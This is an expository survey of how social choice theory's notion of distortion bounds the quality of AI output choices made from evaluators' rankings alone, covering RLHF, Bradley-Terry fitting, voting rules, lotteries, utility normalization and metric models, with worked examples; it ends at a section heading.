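# Choosing among AI outputs from evaluators' rankings alone

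## What rankings reveal about outputs and what they omit

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. To decide which answer it should give, developers usually ask evaluators, mostly people and sometimes other models, to read a few candidate outputs and say which they prefer. Developers use the replies to pick single outputs, train models, and rank finished models. The replies give the order of the outputs but not how much better the preferred one is. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, have spent two decades working out how good a decision can be when it is based only on rankings. Since 2024, some of them have studied the same question in AI.

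### The task and its measure

Several evaluators compare outputs from a fixed list of m candidates for one prompt. Each evaluator either ranks the whole list from best to worst or, more often in AI work, chooses between two outputs from it. Both methods give ordinal data, which record the evaluator's order of preference but not how much better one output is than another. Someone must use these data to select either one output for everybody or a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the outputs. With a lottery, the system draws an output from this distribution each time the prompt comes up. A policy is a rule that gives a lottery for every prompt, and a language model is a policy in this sense.

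The usual assumption is that each evaluator's ranking reflects cardinal utilities, which are numbers for how good each output is for that evaluator, on a scale where differences have meaning. An evaluator with utilities 10, 9 and 0 for three outputs submits the same ranking as one with utilities 10, 1 and 0, although the second output is nearly as good as the first for one evaluator and nearly worthless for the other. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives the traditional reason for not asking for the utilities themselves, which is that people find it much easier to compare options than to assign them numbers, and may not even know their own numbers.

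The standard for judging a choice is average utility, also called utilitarian welfare. Write uᵢ(x) for evaluator i's utility for output x, and let there be n evaluators. Then

W(x) = [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)] / n

and the average utility of a lottery is the mean of W(x) weighted by the lottery's probabilities. Distortion compares the best average utility anyone could have reached with the average utility of what was chosen, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the data:

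distortion = maximum, over all utilities consistent with the data, of W(best output) / W(choice)

Alipour and Goyal (2026) explain in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that a rule with distortion α guarantees at least 1/α of the best achievable average utility, whatever the hidden utilities are. A distortion of 1 is therefore perfect, and a distortion of 4 guarantees at least a quarter of the best average.

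When a single evaluator fully ranks the outputs for a single prompt, the top-ranked output has the highest utility, so choosing it loses nothing. When several evaluators disagree, their rankings do not show whether those who get their preferred output gain more than the others lose. With several prompts, rankings can be insufficient even for a single evaluator, because training can improve outputs on one prompt at the expense of another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that rankings within each prompt do not show which prompt matters more.

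### An even split

Suppose 100 evaluators compare two outputs for a prompt asking whether two medicines are safe to take together. Output A is a two-line answer and output B fills a page. Fifty prefer A and fifty prefer B. The data give no reason to favor either, so the developer chooses A arbitrarily.

Now fill in some utilities that fit these replies. The fifty who prefer A merely like brevity, and have utility 1 for A and 0 for B. The fifty who prefer B actually take the medicines and need the detail; they have utility 1,000 for B and 0 for A. Then

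W(A) = (50 × 1 + 50 × 0) / 100 = 0.5

W(B) = (50 × 0 + 50 × 1,000) / 100 = 500

and the developer has secured a thousandth of what was available. Put a million in place of the 1,000 and the ratio becomes a million. Choosing B would have been no safer, since the same story with the roles swapped fits the replies equally well. Any fixed choice therefore has unbounded distortion, a conclusion that Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, draw from the same split between just two voters.

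A coin toss does far better. Its average utility is ½W(A) + ½W(B), which is at least half the larger of W(A) and W(B) as long as no utility is negative. With the numbers above, the toss yields 250.25 and the best possible is 500, a ratio just under 2. No other lottery has a better worst case. For example, if a lottery picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and nearly all the utility lies with B, the best possible utility is almost 1/0.4, or 2.5, times the lottery's average.

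By the same reasoning, drawing uniformly from m outputs always secures at least 1/m of the best average. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, note that without assumptions about utilities, and with many evaluators, no lottery has a better guarantee. In that case, ignoring the rankings gives as good a guarantee as any use of them, but with a thousand outputs that guarantee is only a thousandth of the best average.

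Even a large majority can favor the option with lower average utility. Flanigan and colleagues imagine a referendum on taller buildings in which 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, who get utility 100 if the proposal passes, and 90% are homeowners, who get utility 1 if it fails. Average utility is 10 if the proposal passes and 0.9 if it fails, but 90% of voters reject it. The numbers are invented, but populations commonly include a small group with a great deal at stake, and a vote count does not measure how much each voter stands to gain or lose.

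Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. Adding 1,000 to every utility in the A and B example leaves all preferences and all differences between utilities unchanged, but the two averages become 1,000.5 and 1,500, and their ratio falls from 1,000 to about 1.5. The measure therefore makes sense only if zero represents something specific, such as an output that does the evaluator no good.

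The dilemma also depends on everyone receiving the same output. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers two equally common types of user, each with utility 1 for its own favorite output and 0 for the other. Any fixed lottery between the two outputs gives an average utility of ½, while a system that can tell the types apart can give each user their favorite and average 1. The dilemma remains if the system cannot tell the types apart or the developer must choose one behavior for everyone.

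### How developers use comparisons

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known use of comparisons, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as a three-step pipeline.

The developer first collects comparisons, in which an evaluator sees a prompt with two outputs and picks one. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts this with an election, where every voter typically ranks a short, fixed ballot. An RLHF evaluator sees only a handful of the unlimited possible outputs, and the developer wants a score that also applies to outputs nobody has compared.

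Next comes fitting that score, the reward. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring x to y a logistic function of the utility difference:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[u(x) − u(y)]))

Here β, the sharpness, measures how reliably evaluators choose the output with higher utility (the technical literature calls it temperature or inverse temperature). Two outputs of equal utility each win half the time. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and β is 5, a utility gap of 0.2 gives the better output about a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 1 gives it more than 99%. As β grows, the better output's chance of winning approaches 100%, whatever the size of the gap.

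This model can describe each evaluator separately, with utilities that vary from person to person. In RLHF, however, the developer fits a single reward function to everyone's choices, as though one somewhat erratic evaluator had made them all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this imaginary evaluator a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

In the last step, the developer trains the policy to produce outputs with high reward within a KL budget. The budget limits the policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy, typically the model before this training. For a trained policy p and a reference policy q, the divergence is the sum over outputs x of p(x) × ln[p(x)/q(x)]. It is zero when the policies agree and grows as p puts more probability on outputs that q rarely produces. If the reference policy gives four outputs equal probability, a policy that always produces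 the same one has a divergence of ln 4, about 1.39, and a budget of that size allows any policy over these outputs. Most developers subtract a penalty for divergence from the reward instead of setting a hard limit, but Gölz and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent.

If A and B are the only candidates and each wins half the comparisons, the fitted rewards are equal. Training with a penalty for departing from the reference policy then leaves the odds between A and B unchanged, so the evaluators' replies make no difference. For example, if the reference policy gave A nine times as often as B, the trained model will too.

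Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of competing models, also fit one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's votes.

### When majorities run in a circle

Majority preferences among three or more outputs can also form a cycle, regardless of how strong each evaluator's preferences are. Suppose 100 evaluators rank outputs X, Y and Z from best to worst. Forty rank them X, Y, Z; thirty-five rank them Y, Z, X; and twenty-five rank them Z, X, Y. X's win rate against Y, meaning the share of their comparisons that X wins, is 65%. Y's win rate against Z is 75%, and Z's against X is 60%. Each evaluator is consistent, but this pattern, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle, means that a majority prefers another output to whichever one the developer picks.

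| Output | Win rate against X | Win rate against Y | Win rate against Z | Average win rate | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 65% | 40% | 52.5% | 50% |
| Y | 35% | – | 75% | 55% | 20% |
| Z | 60% | 25% | – | 42.5% | 30% |

The Borda rule picks the output with the highest average win rate against the other candidates, in this case Y. This eighteenth-century voting rule is also implicit in RLHF. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for each output, the Bradley-Terry fit orders the outputs by their Borda scores.

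A maximal lottery is a lottery that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise comparisons. For these evaluators, it picks X with probability 0.5, Z with probability 0.3 and Y with probability 0.2. Against an opponent that always offers Y, the lottery wins by 30 percentage points (65 to 35) when it draws X, loses by 50 when it draws Z, and ties when it draws Y. Its average margin is therefore 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0. The average margin is also zero against X and against Z, so no mixture of the three can beat the lottery on average. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this idea to training by searching for a policy that no rival policy within the KL budget beats in comparisons.

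The Borda winner here is the output that the maximal lottery draws least often, and we can't tell from the rankings which rule serves the evaluators better on average. Each of the three outputs is some group's first choice, so any of them could be the best choice on average if that group values it highly enough, as with the readers who needed output B.

### From voting theory to AI

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 with software agents in mind. Such agents may have an exact utility for every option but still have to vote by ranking them. The idea then spread from single-winner elections to committees, budgets and matching problems, according to Anshelevich and colleagues.

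Dai and Fleisig proposed applying distortion to RLHF in 2024, but warned that its definition, built for finite ballots and noiseless votes, would need rethinking. In 2025, Gölz and colleagues published what they believe is the first systematic study of distortion in AI alignment. They model each evaluator's choices as noisy and take the worst case over all populations with utilities between 0 and 1. Their benchmark is the best policy within the same KL budget, so a training method isn't penalized for losses that the budget makes unavoidable.

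Because rankings alone guarantee so little, every stronger result adds an assumption about utilities, and researchers disagree about which one to add. The oldest proposal puts all evaluators on a common scale, usually by assuming that each one's utilities are non-negative and sum to 1. Flanigan and colleagues interpret this normalization as assuming that evaluators have equal amounts at stake, so the proposal depends on whether they do. Other results assume that utilities have a geometric structure. Nisarg Shah works with a model in which a candidate is worse for a voter the farther apart they are in some unknown space, while Ge and colleagues derive utility from features that the outputs share and evaluators weigh differently. These results require a single geometry that fits both the outputs and the evaluators.

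Gölz and colleagues, and later Alipour and Goyal, try to infer strength of preference from inconsistencies in evaluators' choices. If people waver more between outputs they value almost equally, win rates partly reflect how strongly they prefer one output to another. This requires each evaluator's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model or something close to it. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) instead assume that evaluators' utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, in which case the majority's favorite in any pair is also the one with the higher average utility.

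Two further groups reject the problem as posed. Whitfill and Slocum argue that rankings are the wrong data and that developers should ask evaluators how much better one output is than another. This works only if evaluators can answer in a meaningful unit, and they propose money. The other group objects to average utility as the standard. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one output gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the evaluators 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, so anyone who still prefers the first output must think that the distribution of utility among evaluators matters as well as the total.

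## The case for putting every evaluator on a common scale

The even split between outputs A and B was risky because there was no limit on how strongly an evaluator could prefer one to the other. The oldest remedy assumes that every evaluator has the same total utility to spread over the outputs. The rankings then limit how high or low each output's average utility can be, so a developer can bound the loss from a wrong choice without asking evaluators for numerical scores.

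*Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest argument for this approach, which is called implicit utilitarian voting. It assumes that people have utilities, at least implicitly, and aims to make their sum as large as possible. Rankings stand in for the utilities because people rank more easily than they rate, and their everyday choices often reveal an order of preference anyway. The best voting rule is then the one that secures the most utility given what the rankings show. Boutilier and colleagues had in mind recommender systems, web search and product design, where votes are collected to serve users well, and choosing a language model's outputs is a similar task.

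### Two common scales

Under the unit-sum assumption, each evaluator's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Boutilier and colleagues describe this as giving everyone an equal pool of "utility points". Under the unit-range assumption, each evaluator's highest utility is 1 and the rest lie between 0 and 1. Some authors also require the lowest to be 0.

An evaluator with raw utilities 10, 9 and 0 has unit-sum utilities of about 0.53, 0.47 and 0, and unit-range utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0. Both scales preserve how close the second output is to the first, and both remove differences in size between evaluators, so someone with raw utilities 10,000, 9,000 and 0 gets the same numbers.

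Now return to the even split and suppose the developer picks A. Under unit-sum, anyone who prefers A must have a utility of at least ½ for it. In the worst case, those evaluators barely care and have ½ for each output, while those who prefer B have 1 for B and 0 for A. Then

W(A) = ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼

W(B) = ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

and the choice loses a factor of 3, as Anshelevich and colleagues show with the same example. A coin toss earns exactly ½, because each evaluator's two utilities add up to 1. The best possible average is ¾, so the toss loses a factor of 1.5 at most.

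With the same votes, if only each evaluator's top utility is set to 1, a fixed choice can lose a factor of 2 and the toss a factor of 4/3. Unit-range utilities also set the bottom utility to 0, so every evaluator has 1 for one output and 0 for the other. The averages are then equal, and either choice is optimal. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the scale.

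### What a fixed choice can lose

When there are m > 2 candidates, the plurality rule, which picks the output that the most evaluators rank first, never loses more than a factor of m² in average utility. At least 1/m of the evaluators must rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, since a favorite is worth at least the evaluator's average utility of 1/m. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and no output can average more than 1.

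No rule that picks a single output improves on this by more than a constant factor. Anshelevich and colleagues sketch why. To illustrate their argument, suppose 100 evaluators rank twelve outputs. Ten of the outputs are each the favorite of ten evaluators. The other two, P and Q, are each the second choice of fifty, and everyone with the same favorite has the same second choice. If the rule picks P or Q, the evaluators may all care only about their favorites, which would make the pick worth nothing. If it picks one of the favorites, the ten evaluators who ranked it first may value all twelve outputs equally, at 1/12 each, while nobody else gets anything from it. Its average utility is then 1/120. Suppose those ten ranked P second. Then Q may be worth ½ to each of the fifty evaluators who ranked it second, for an average of just over ¼. That is 31 times as much, and the ratio grows in proportion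 to m² as outputs are added to the pattern.

Some rules that use more of each ranking do far worse than plurality. Suppose half the evaluators rank four outputs A, C, D, B and the other half B, C, D, A. The Borda rule picks C, whose average win rate is 67%, against 50% for A and for B. If everyone cares only about their favorite, C is worth nothing to anyone while A and B average ½ each, so Borda's loss is unbounded. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023) report in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* that the Copeland rule, which picks the output that beats the most others by majority, also has unbounded loss.

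Borda can do well on average even though its worst case is unbounded. Boutilier and colleagues also studied evaluators whose utility for each output is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An output that such an evaluator ranks k-th out of m has an expected utility of (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), which falls by the same amount with each place, as Borda points do. Borda therefore maximizes expected average utility among all rules under this model. The model makes every ranking equally likely, which Boutilier and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

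### How a lottery reduces the loss

If each evaluator's scores for the m candidates sum to 1, picking a candidate uniformly at random gives an expected average score of exactly 1/m. No candidate can average more than 1, so the best one is at most m times better. This worst-case guarantee is better than that of any rule that picks a candidate without randomizing. Setting the probabilities based on the rankings can reduce the factor to the order of √m, but no lower.

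Boutilier and colleagues prove that every lottery rule can lose a factor of order √m in average value, where m is the number of outputs. For example, suppose there are 100 outputs and ten equal groups of evaluators, each with its own favorite. Any lottery must give at least one of these ten favorites a probability of 10% or less. Suppose the group that likes this output values it at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values each output at 0.01. This favorite then averages 0.109 and every other output 0.009. The lottery averages at most 0.019, so the favorite's average is at least 5.7 times the lottery's.

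They also came close to matching that limit with a simple rule. An evaluator who ranks an output k-th can have a utility of at most 1/k for it, because the k − 1 outputs above it are worth at least as much and the evaluator's utilities sum to 1. Adding up 1/k over all evaluators gives the output's harmonic score, which is an upper bound on its total utility. Under the harmonic rule, a coin toss decides how to draw the output. On heads, each output's probability is proportional to its harmonic score, and on tails, all outputs are equally likely. An output with a high score has a decent chance of being drawn on heads, while one with a low score can't have much more total utility than a uniform draw gives on average. With m outputs, the loss is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)), or about 47 for 100 outputs.

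Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues removed the logarithm in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) with a rule built on stable lotteries. The rule aims to avoid neglecting any large group of evaluators, since a neglected group may be the one that cares most. It uses shortlists of √m outputs, so ten when there are 100 candidates. Ideally, for every output left off a shortlist, fewer than one in √m evaluators would prefer that output to everything on the list. For some sets of rankings, no shortlist meets this condition. A stable lottery is a probability distribution over shortlists that meets it on average, and one always exists.

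The existence proof treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses a distribution over shortlists of k outputs. An opponent then names an output, trying to make as many evaluators as possible prefer it to every output on the list. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of such a game doesn't depend on who commits first, so we can assume the opponent first announces the probabilities with which they will name each output. The first player can respond by filling the shortlist with k independent draws from those same probabilities. The opponent's output and the k outputs on the list are then k + 1 independent draws from one distribution, so for any evaluator, the chance that the opponent's is strictly the best is at most 1/(k + 1), which is less than the 1/k allowed. An algorithm for zero-sum games finds the distribution over shortlists in polynomial time.

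The stable lottery rule then tosses a coin. On heads it draws a shortlist from the stable lottery and picks one of its members at random, and on tails it picks uniformly from all m outputs. To bound the loss, compare the rule with any output x:

1. Take the average utilities of all the outputs on a shortlist and add them up. The sum is at least W(x) minus the share of evaluators who prefer x to the whole list. Everyone else likes something on the list at least as much as x, and those who don't lose at most 1 each.
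2. On average over the stable lottery, that share is below 1/√m. A random member of the shortlist earns 1/√m of the sum, so heads yields at least W(x)/√m − 1/m.
3. Tails yields at least 1/m.
4. With probability ½ for each, the rule earns at least W(x)/(2√m).

The loss is therefore at most 2√m, or 20 for 100 outputs. As Ebadian and colleagues point out, no rule can guarantee a loss below √m/2, so the stable lottery rule is within a factor of four of the best possible. The proof assumes only that no utility exceeds 1 and that each evaluator's utilities add up to at least 1, so it also covers unit-range utilities. For those utilities, the harmonic rule does much worse, with a loss of order m^(2/3) or slightly more. The harmonic rule's one advantage is that no evaluator can gain by submitting a false ranking.

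In the case where Borda failed, the shortlist of A and B contains every evaluator's favorite, so it is stable by itself. The rule chooses A and B with probability 37.5% each, and C and D with probability 12.5% each. If evaluators care only about their favorites, the rule scores 0.375 out of a possible 0.5.

### Exact worst cases for a few candidates

Such bounds are designed for large m and are loose when there are only four or five outputs. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues showed in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* how to compute the exact loss under unit-sum. They proved that the worst case for any lottery occurs when utilities are dichotomous, meaning that each evaluator gets utility 1/r from each of their top r outputs and none from the rest, where r can differ between evaluators.

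The proof starts from the definition of distortion. A lottery p has distortion at most d if, for every output x and all utilities that fit the rankings, W(x) − d × W(p) is at most zero. This expression is an average of terms, one per evaluator, so the worst case can be found one evaluator at a time. Each term is also linear in that evaluator's utilities, and any unit-sum utilities that fit a ranking are a weighted average of dichotomous ones. For example, utilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the weighted average of (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A linear expression can't be larger at a weighted average than at every point being averaged, so one of the dichotomous cases is always at least as bad.

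Instead of infinitely many possible utilities, each evaluator now has just m. Write Pᵢ(r) for the total probability that the lottery gives to evaluator i's top r outputs, and let Iᵢ(x, r) be 1 if x is among those r outputs and 0 otherwise. The lottery has distortion of at most d exactly when, for every output x,

Σᵢ maxᵣ (1/r) × [Iᵢ(x, r) − d × Pᵢ(r)] ≤ 0

The best lottery is the one that satisfies these conditions with the smallest d. The conditions multiply the unknown d by the unknown probabilities, which would normally make the problem hard, but substituting q(x) = d × p(x) makes them linear. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the q(x) add up to d, so the task is to minimize their sum. Dividing each q(x) by that sum gives back the lottery. This linear program is fast enough to run on large sets of collected rankings. Its number of variables and conditions grows in proportion to n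 × m, compared with n × m² for the program that Boutilier and colleagues devised.

A small example shows what the program balances. Suppose three evaluators rank three outputs as A > B > C, B > A > C, and A > C > B. Always choosing A risks a factor of 2.5, because the second evaluator may care only about B while the other two are indifferent. The best lottery picks A with probability 10/17 and B with probability 7/17, and never picks C. Its worst loss is a factor of 17/11, or about 1.55. This loss occurs both when the second evaluator cares only about B and the others are indifferent, and when the first and third care only about A and the second is indifferent. Shifting probability between A and B would increase the loss in one of these cases.

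Ebadian and colleagues also computed exact worst cases for randomized scoring rules. These rules give each output points based on its place in each ranking, then pick an output with probability proportional to its total points. Randomized plurality, for instance, gives a point only for first place, which is equivalent to picking an evaluator at random and using their favorite.

| Worst-case loss (unit-sum) | 2 outputs | 3 outputs | 4 outputs | 5 outputs |
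|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit that no lottery rule can beat | 1.500 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |
| Best randomized scoring rule | 1.500 | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Randomized harmonic (1, ½, ⅓, …) | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| Golden Rule (harmonic plus 1/m for every place) | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| Randomized Borda (points fall evenly by place) | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Randomized plurality (a point for first place only) | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
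| Randomized veto (a point for all but last place) | 1.522 | 2.414 | 3.621 | 4.828 |
| Best fixed-choice scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.333 | 11.418 |

The gap between the last row and the others is the strongest practical argument for lotteries. With five candidates, a scoring rule that always picks the top scorer can lose a factor of 11, while a good lottery loses a factor of less than 2.5. Language models already draw their outputs at random, so a developer would have to change little to use a lottery.

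The table also shows that the best lottery depends on the number of outputs, m. The Golden Rule has the best guarantee of any randomized scoring rule when m is large, but plain harmonic points do better for three to five outputs. The Golden Rule's extra 1/m for every place works like occasionally picking an output uniformly at random. This protects against neglecting an output when there are very many, but with five it mostly wastes probability on outputs that people rank low. The best scoring rule for five outputs gives about 66% of its points to first place, 21% to second, 9% to third, 4% to fourth and none to last.

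### Do evaluators have equal totals?

Everything so far depends on the common scale, which also changes the result for the question about the two medicines. On a unit-sum scale, the people taking the medicines have a utility of 1 for the detailed answer instead of 1,000, the same as the others have for the short one. The two outputs now tie, so choosing A counts as perfect. The people taking the medicines are no better off than before, but the measure no longer includes their loss.

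There are two ways to defend putting every evaluator on a common scale. One is to claim that evaluators have roughly equal amounts at stake. This is an empirical claim, and it doesn't have to be exactly true. If the largest total at stake is at most c times the smallest, every guarantee in this section holds with the loss multiplied by at most c. That bound is reassuring when people are judging the tone of an email, where c may be about 3, but useless for the medicines, where c is 1,000.

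The other defense is ethical. Gkatzelis and colleagues allow evaluators to have any utilities and make the normalized sum the objective, partly because this treats everyone equally. The mathematics is identical and no longer depends on a doubtful assumption about evaluators' actual utilities. But the guarantee then applies to the normalized sum rather than to average utility, so it still does not establish how much good an output does.

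*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons researchers give for normalizing. Several are ethical, such as that each voter should have an equal say, or that what matters is the fraction of their own maximum happiness each person gets. Another is that a common scale stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating, which is a good reason when people report numbers but a weak one when they only submit rankings. One reason, which Aziz calls "self-serving", is that without normalization there is little hope of proving a reasonable bound.

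He adds his own justification, which doesn't require comparing utility between people. Suppose a choice secures at least half of the best normalized average. Then no alternative can give every evaluator more than twice the utility they get from that choice, because its normalized average would then exceed the best one. Whether an alternative doubles someone's utility doesn't depend on the units, so this holds whatever the evaluators' real scales are. The result is correct but weak. Choosing the strict favorite of a single evaluator passes this test, since any alternative makes that evaluator worse off. Output A also passes, even when it delivers a thousandth of the available utility.

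People who agree that everyone should have an equal say still have to decide which scale provides it. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* attributes this objection to the economist Amartya Sen, who made it in 1970. Setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1 looks fair, but so does setting the worst to 0 and the sum of the values of all their options to 1, and the two scales can lead to different choices.

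Unit-sum and unit-range scales can disagree seriously. Suppose nine evaluators consider ten outputs, one of which, H, is offensive. One evaluator likes H and nothing else. The other eight find H unacceptable and the remaining outputs equally good. On a unit-sum scale, the first evaluator has a utility of 1 for H, while each of the others has a utility of only 1/9 for each acceptable output. H therefore averages 0.111 and every other output averages 0.099, so H ranks first even though eight of the nine evaluators rank it last. On a unit-range scale, each acceptable output has a total utility of 8 and H has a total of 1. Unit-sum gives the most influence to people who want one particular thing and the least to people who only want to rule one thing out, which is bad when the aim is to avoid harmful outputs.

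Unit-sum is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which language models often produce. If one evaluator prefers A and another prefers B, each output averages ½. If a paraphrase of B is added, the evaluator who prefers B must split their points between the two versions. A still averages ½, but B drops to ¼. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares five ways of scaling utilities and finds that only the unit-range method is unaffected by clones. The four affected methods include Sen's version of unit-sum, which sets the worst option at 0.

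*Statistical normalization methods* raises a deeper problem with both scales. Rescaling utilities separately for each set of options can produce circular advice: choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The article proposes giving everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of spread, and setting the scale once across all the choices that might arise. An evaluator could then care more about a medical question than about a limerick, which isn't possible when each prompt is scaled separately. But the evaluator's total for any one prompt could then be close to zero, and the guarantees in this section would no longer apply because they rely on a fixed total for each prompt.

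Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that the standard theory of utility, which builds a person's utilities from their choices between gambles, offers little basis for comparing one person's utilities with another's. They argue that such comparisons are still close enough to valid in many commercial settings. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Sen and the economist John Weymark went further and argued that the sum of these utilities can't be treated as the sum of people's well-being without a separate argument.

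### Where zero lies

A common scale fixes the unit of utility but not the zero point, and under unit-sum scaling the zero point affects how much influence each evaluator has. If we add 10 to each utility of the evaluator with utilities 10, 9 and 0, the gap between their best and worst outputs after rescaling falls from 0.53 to 0.20, so they have less than half as much influence.

The choice of zero also makes the guarantees look better. When the developer picked A in the even split, A's average utility was ¼, and B's would have been ¾. All of A's ¼ came from indifferent evaluators, who would have got just as much from B. Choosing A therefore added nothing for anyone, and the loss is a factor of 3 rather than infinite only because indifferent evaluators count as half satisfied with either output. This is reasonable if ½ really is the value of a decent answer, but if it is a by-product of making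 the utilities add up to 1, the factor of 3 has no practical meaning.

Harmful outputs cause more trouble, because every result in this section assumes that no utility is negative. If A averages +1 and B averages −1, a coin toss between them has an expected utility of zero, so the ratio of the best output's utility to that of the toss is infinite. Rules that use a uniform random draw to secure their guarantee are especially vulnerable, since they sometimes pick an output that everyone ranks last. Ebadian and colleagues noted in 2022 that one can move probability from an output to another that everyone prefers without weakening the guarantee, and a developer should do so. This doesn't help with an output that a few people like and that badly harms the rest. If we measured the loss as a difference, W(best output) − W(choice), the choice of zero point would no longer matter, but everyone's utilities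 would still have to be in the same unit.

### When the list of candidates keeps growing

All these bounds weaken as the number of outputs, m, grows, and a language model can always produce another output. With a million outputs, the stable lottery rule guarantees only 1/2,000 of the best average, and no rule can guarantee more than 1/500. Restricting the choice to five outputs brings the worst-case loss below a factor of 2.5, but that is relative to the best of those five, which may all be mediocre.

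Choosing well is harder still if outputs arrive one at a time and the developer can't return to a discarded one. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, studied this case for a rule that always holds a single current choice. In their worst case, half of the evaluators who ranked the current choice first prefer each new output, and everyone else ranks the new output last. Whether or not the rule switches, its choice then has half as many first-place votes as before, and this continues until only one is left. With 1,024 evaluators and twelve outputs, the loss can exceed a factor of 8,000, compared with at most 144 for plurality when all twelve are available at once. A lottery based on the harmonic rule avoids this. Under that rule, a new output never increases the probability of an existing one, so the developer can switch to each new output with the right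 probability and end up with the same lottery, and the same guarantee, as if all the outputs had been available from the start.

That guarantee still weakens as the list of outputs grows. Under unit-sum, how much an evaluator values a thousand outputs places almost no limit on how much they might value the next one, which is why other researchers assume that utility comes from a small number of features that outputs share.

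## The case for assuming that utilities follow distances or shared features

Some researchers assume that evaluators' utilities for different outputs are related, so that each preference carries information about others. One version of this assumption treats evaluators and outputs as points in a space, where people prefer the outputs nearest to them. Another holds that utility comes from a limited number of features that outputs share. Under either version, a developer can get guarantees that don't weaken as the number of outputs, m, grows.

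### Costs as distances

Suppose evaluators and outputs are points in a space, and evaluator i's dissatisfaction with output x is the distance d(i, x) between them. Each evaluator ranks outputs from nearest to farthest, and the developer sees the rankings but not the points. The space can have any shape as long as distances obey the triangle inequality, which means the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third. Economists have long used such models for elections, with political positions as the points. For AI outputs, the space might represent length, tone and reading level.

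Let C(x) be the average distance from the evaluators to output x. Since lower costs are better, metric distortion puts the choice on top:

metric distortion = maximum, over all distances consistent with the rankings, of C(choice) / C(best output)

A value of 1 is still perfect, and 3 means the chosen output may be three times as far from the evaluators overall as the best output is. Evaluators don't have to share a scale, so one can be far from every output and another close to them all.

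Take the even split again, and suppose the developer picks A. In the worst case, those who prefer B are exactly at B, while those who prefer A are halfway between the two. If A and B are 2 apart, then

C(A) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5

C(B) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

and the choice costs 3 times the optimum. A coin toss costs 1 on average, or twice the optimum. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, use this case to explain why no fixed choice can guarantee less than 3 and no lottery less than 2.

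The triangle inequality rules out a larger loss. Anyone who prefers A to B must be at least half the A–B distance from B, and anyone who prefers B is farther from A than from B by at most the full A–B distance. So if a share s of evaluators prefers A, C(A) is at most (2/s − 1) × C(B). That factor is 3 for an even split but only about 1.2 when 90% prefer A, so under this assumption a large majority is strong evidence that A is at least nearly as good as B.

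But this doesn't help the people taking the two medicines. Their utility gap between the answers was 1,000, against a gap of 1 for those who like brevity. We can reproduce these gaps as distances by putting A and B 1,000 apart, with the people taking the medicines at B and the others 499.5 from A and 500.5 from B. Then C(A) is 749.75 and C(B) is 250.25, a ratio just under 3. The difference between them is 499.5, the same as when the ratio was 1,000. The ratio falls only because the triangle inequality forces the people who like brevity to be about 500 from both answers, so even the best output has a large average distance. If either answer would suit those people well, the factor of 3 doesn't apply.

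A bound on costs also differs from a bound on utilities. Ge and colleagues point out that subtracting utilities from 1 gives costs that fit the metric framework, but that the two objectives still differ. If the best output has an average utility of 0.95, its cost is 0.05, and a choice with three times that cost still has a utility of 0.85. If the best output averages only 0.6, three times its cost is more than 1, so the guarantee allows a choice with a utility of 0. The metric guarantee is therefore strong when some output suits nearly everyone, but weak when evaluators disagree deeply.

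### From a factor of 5 to a factor of 3

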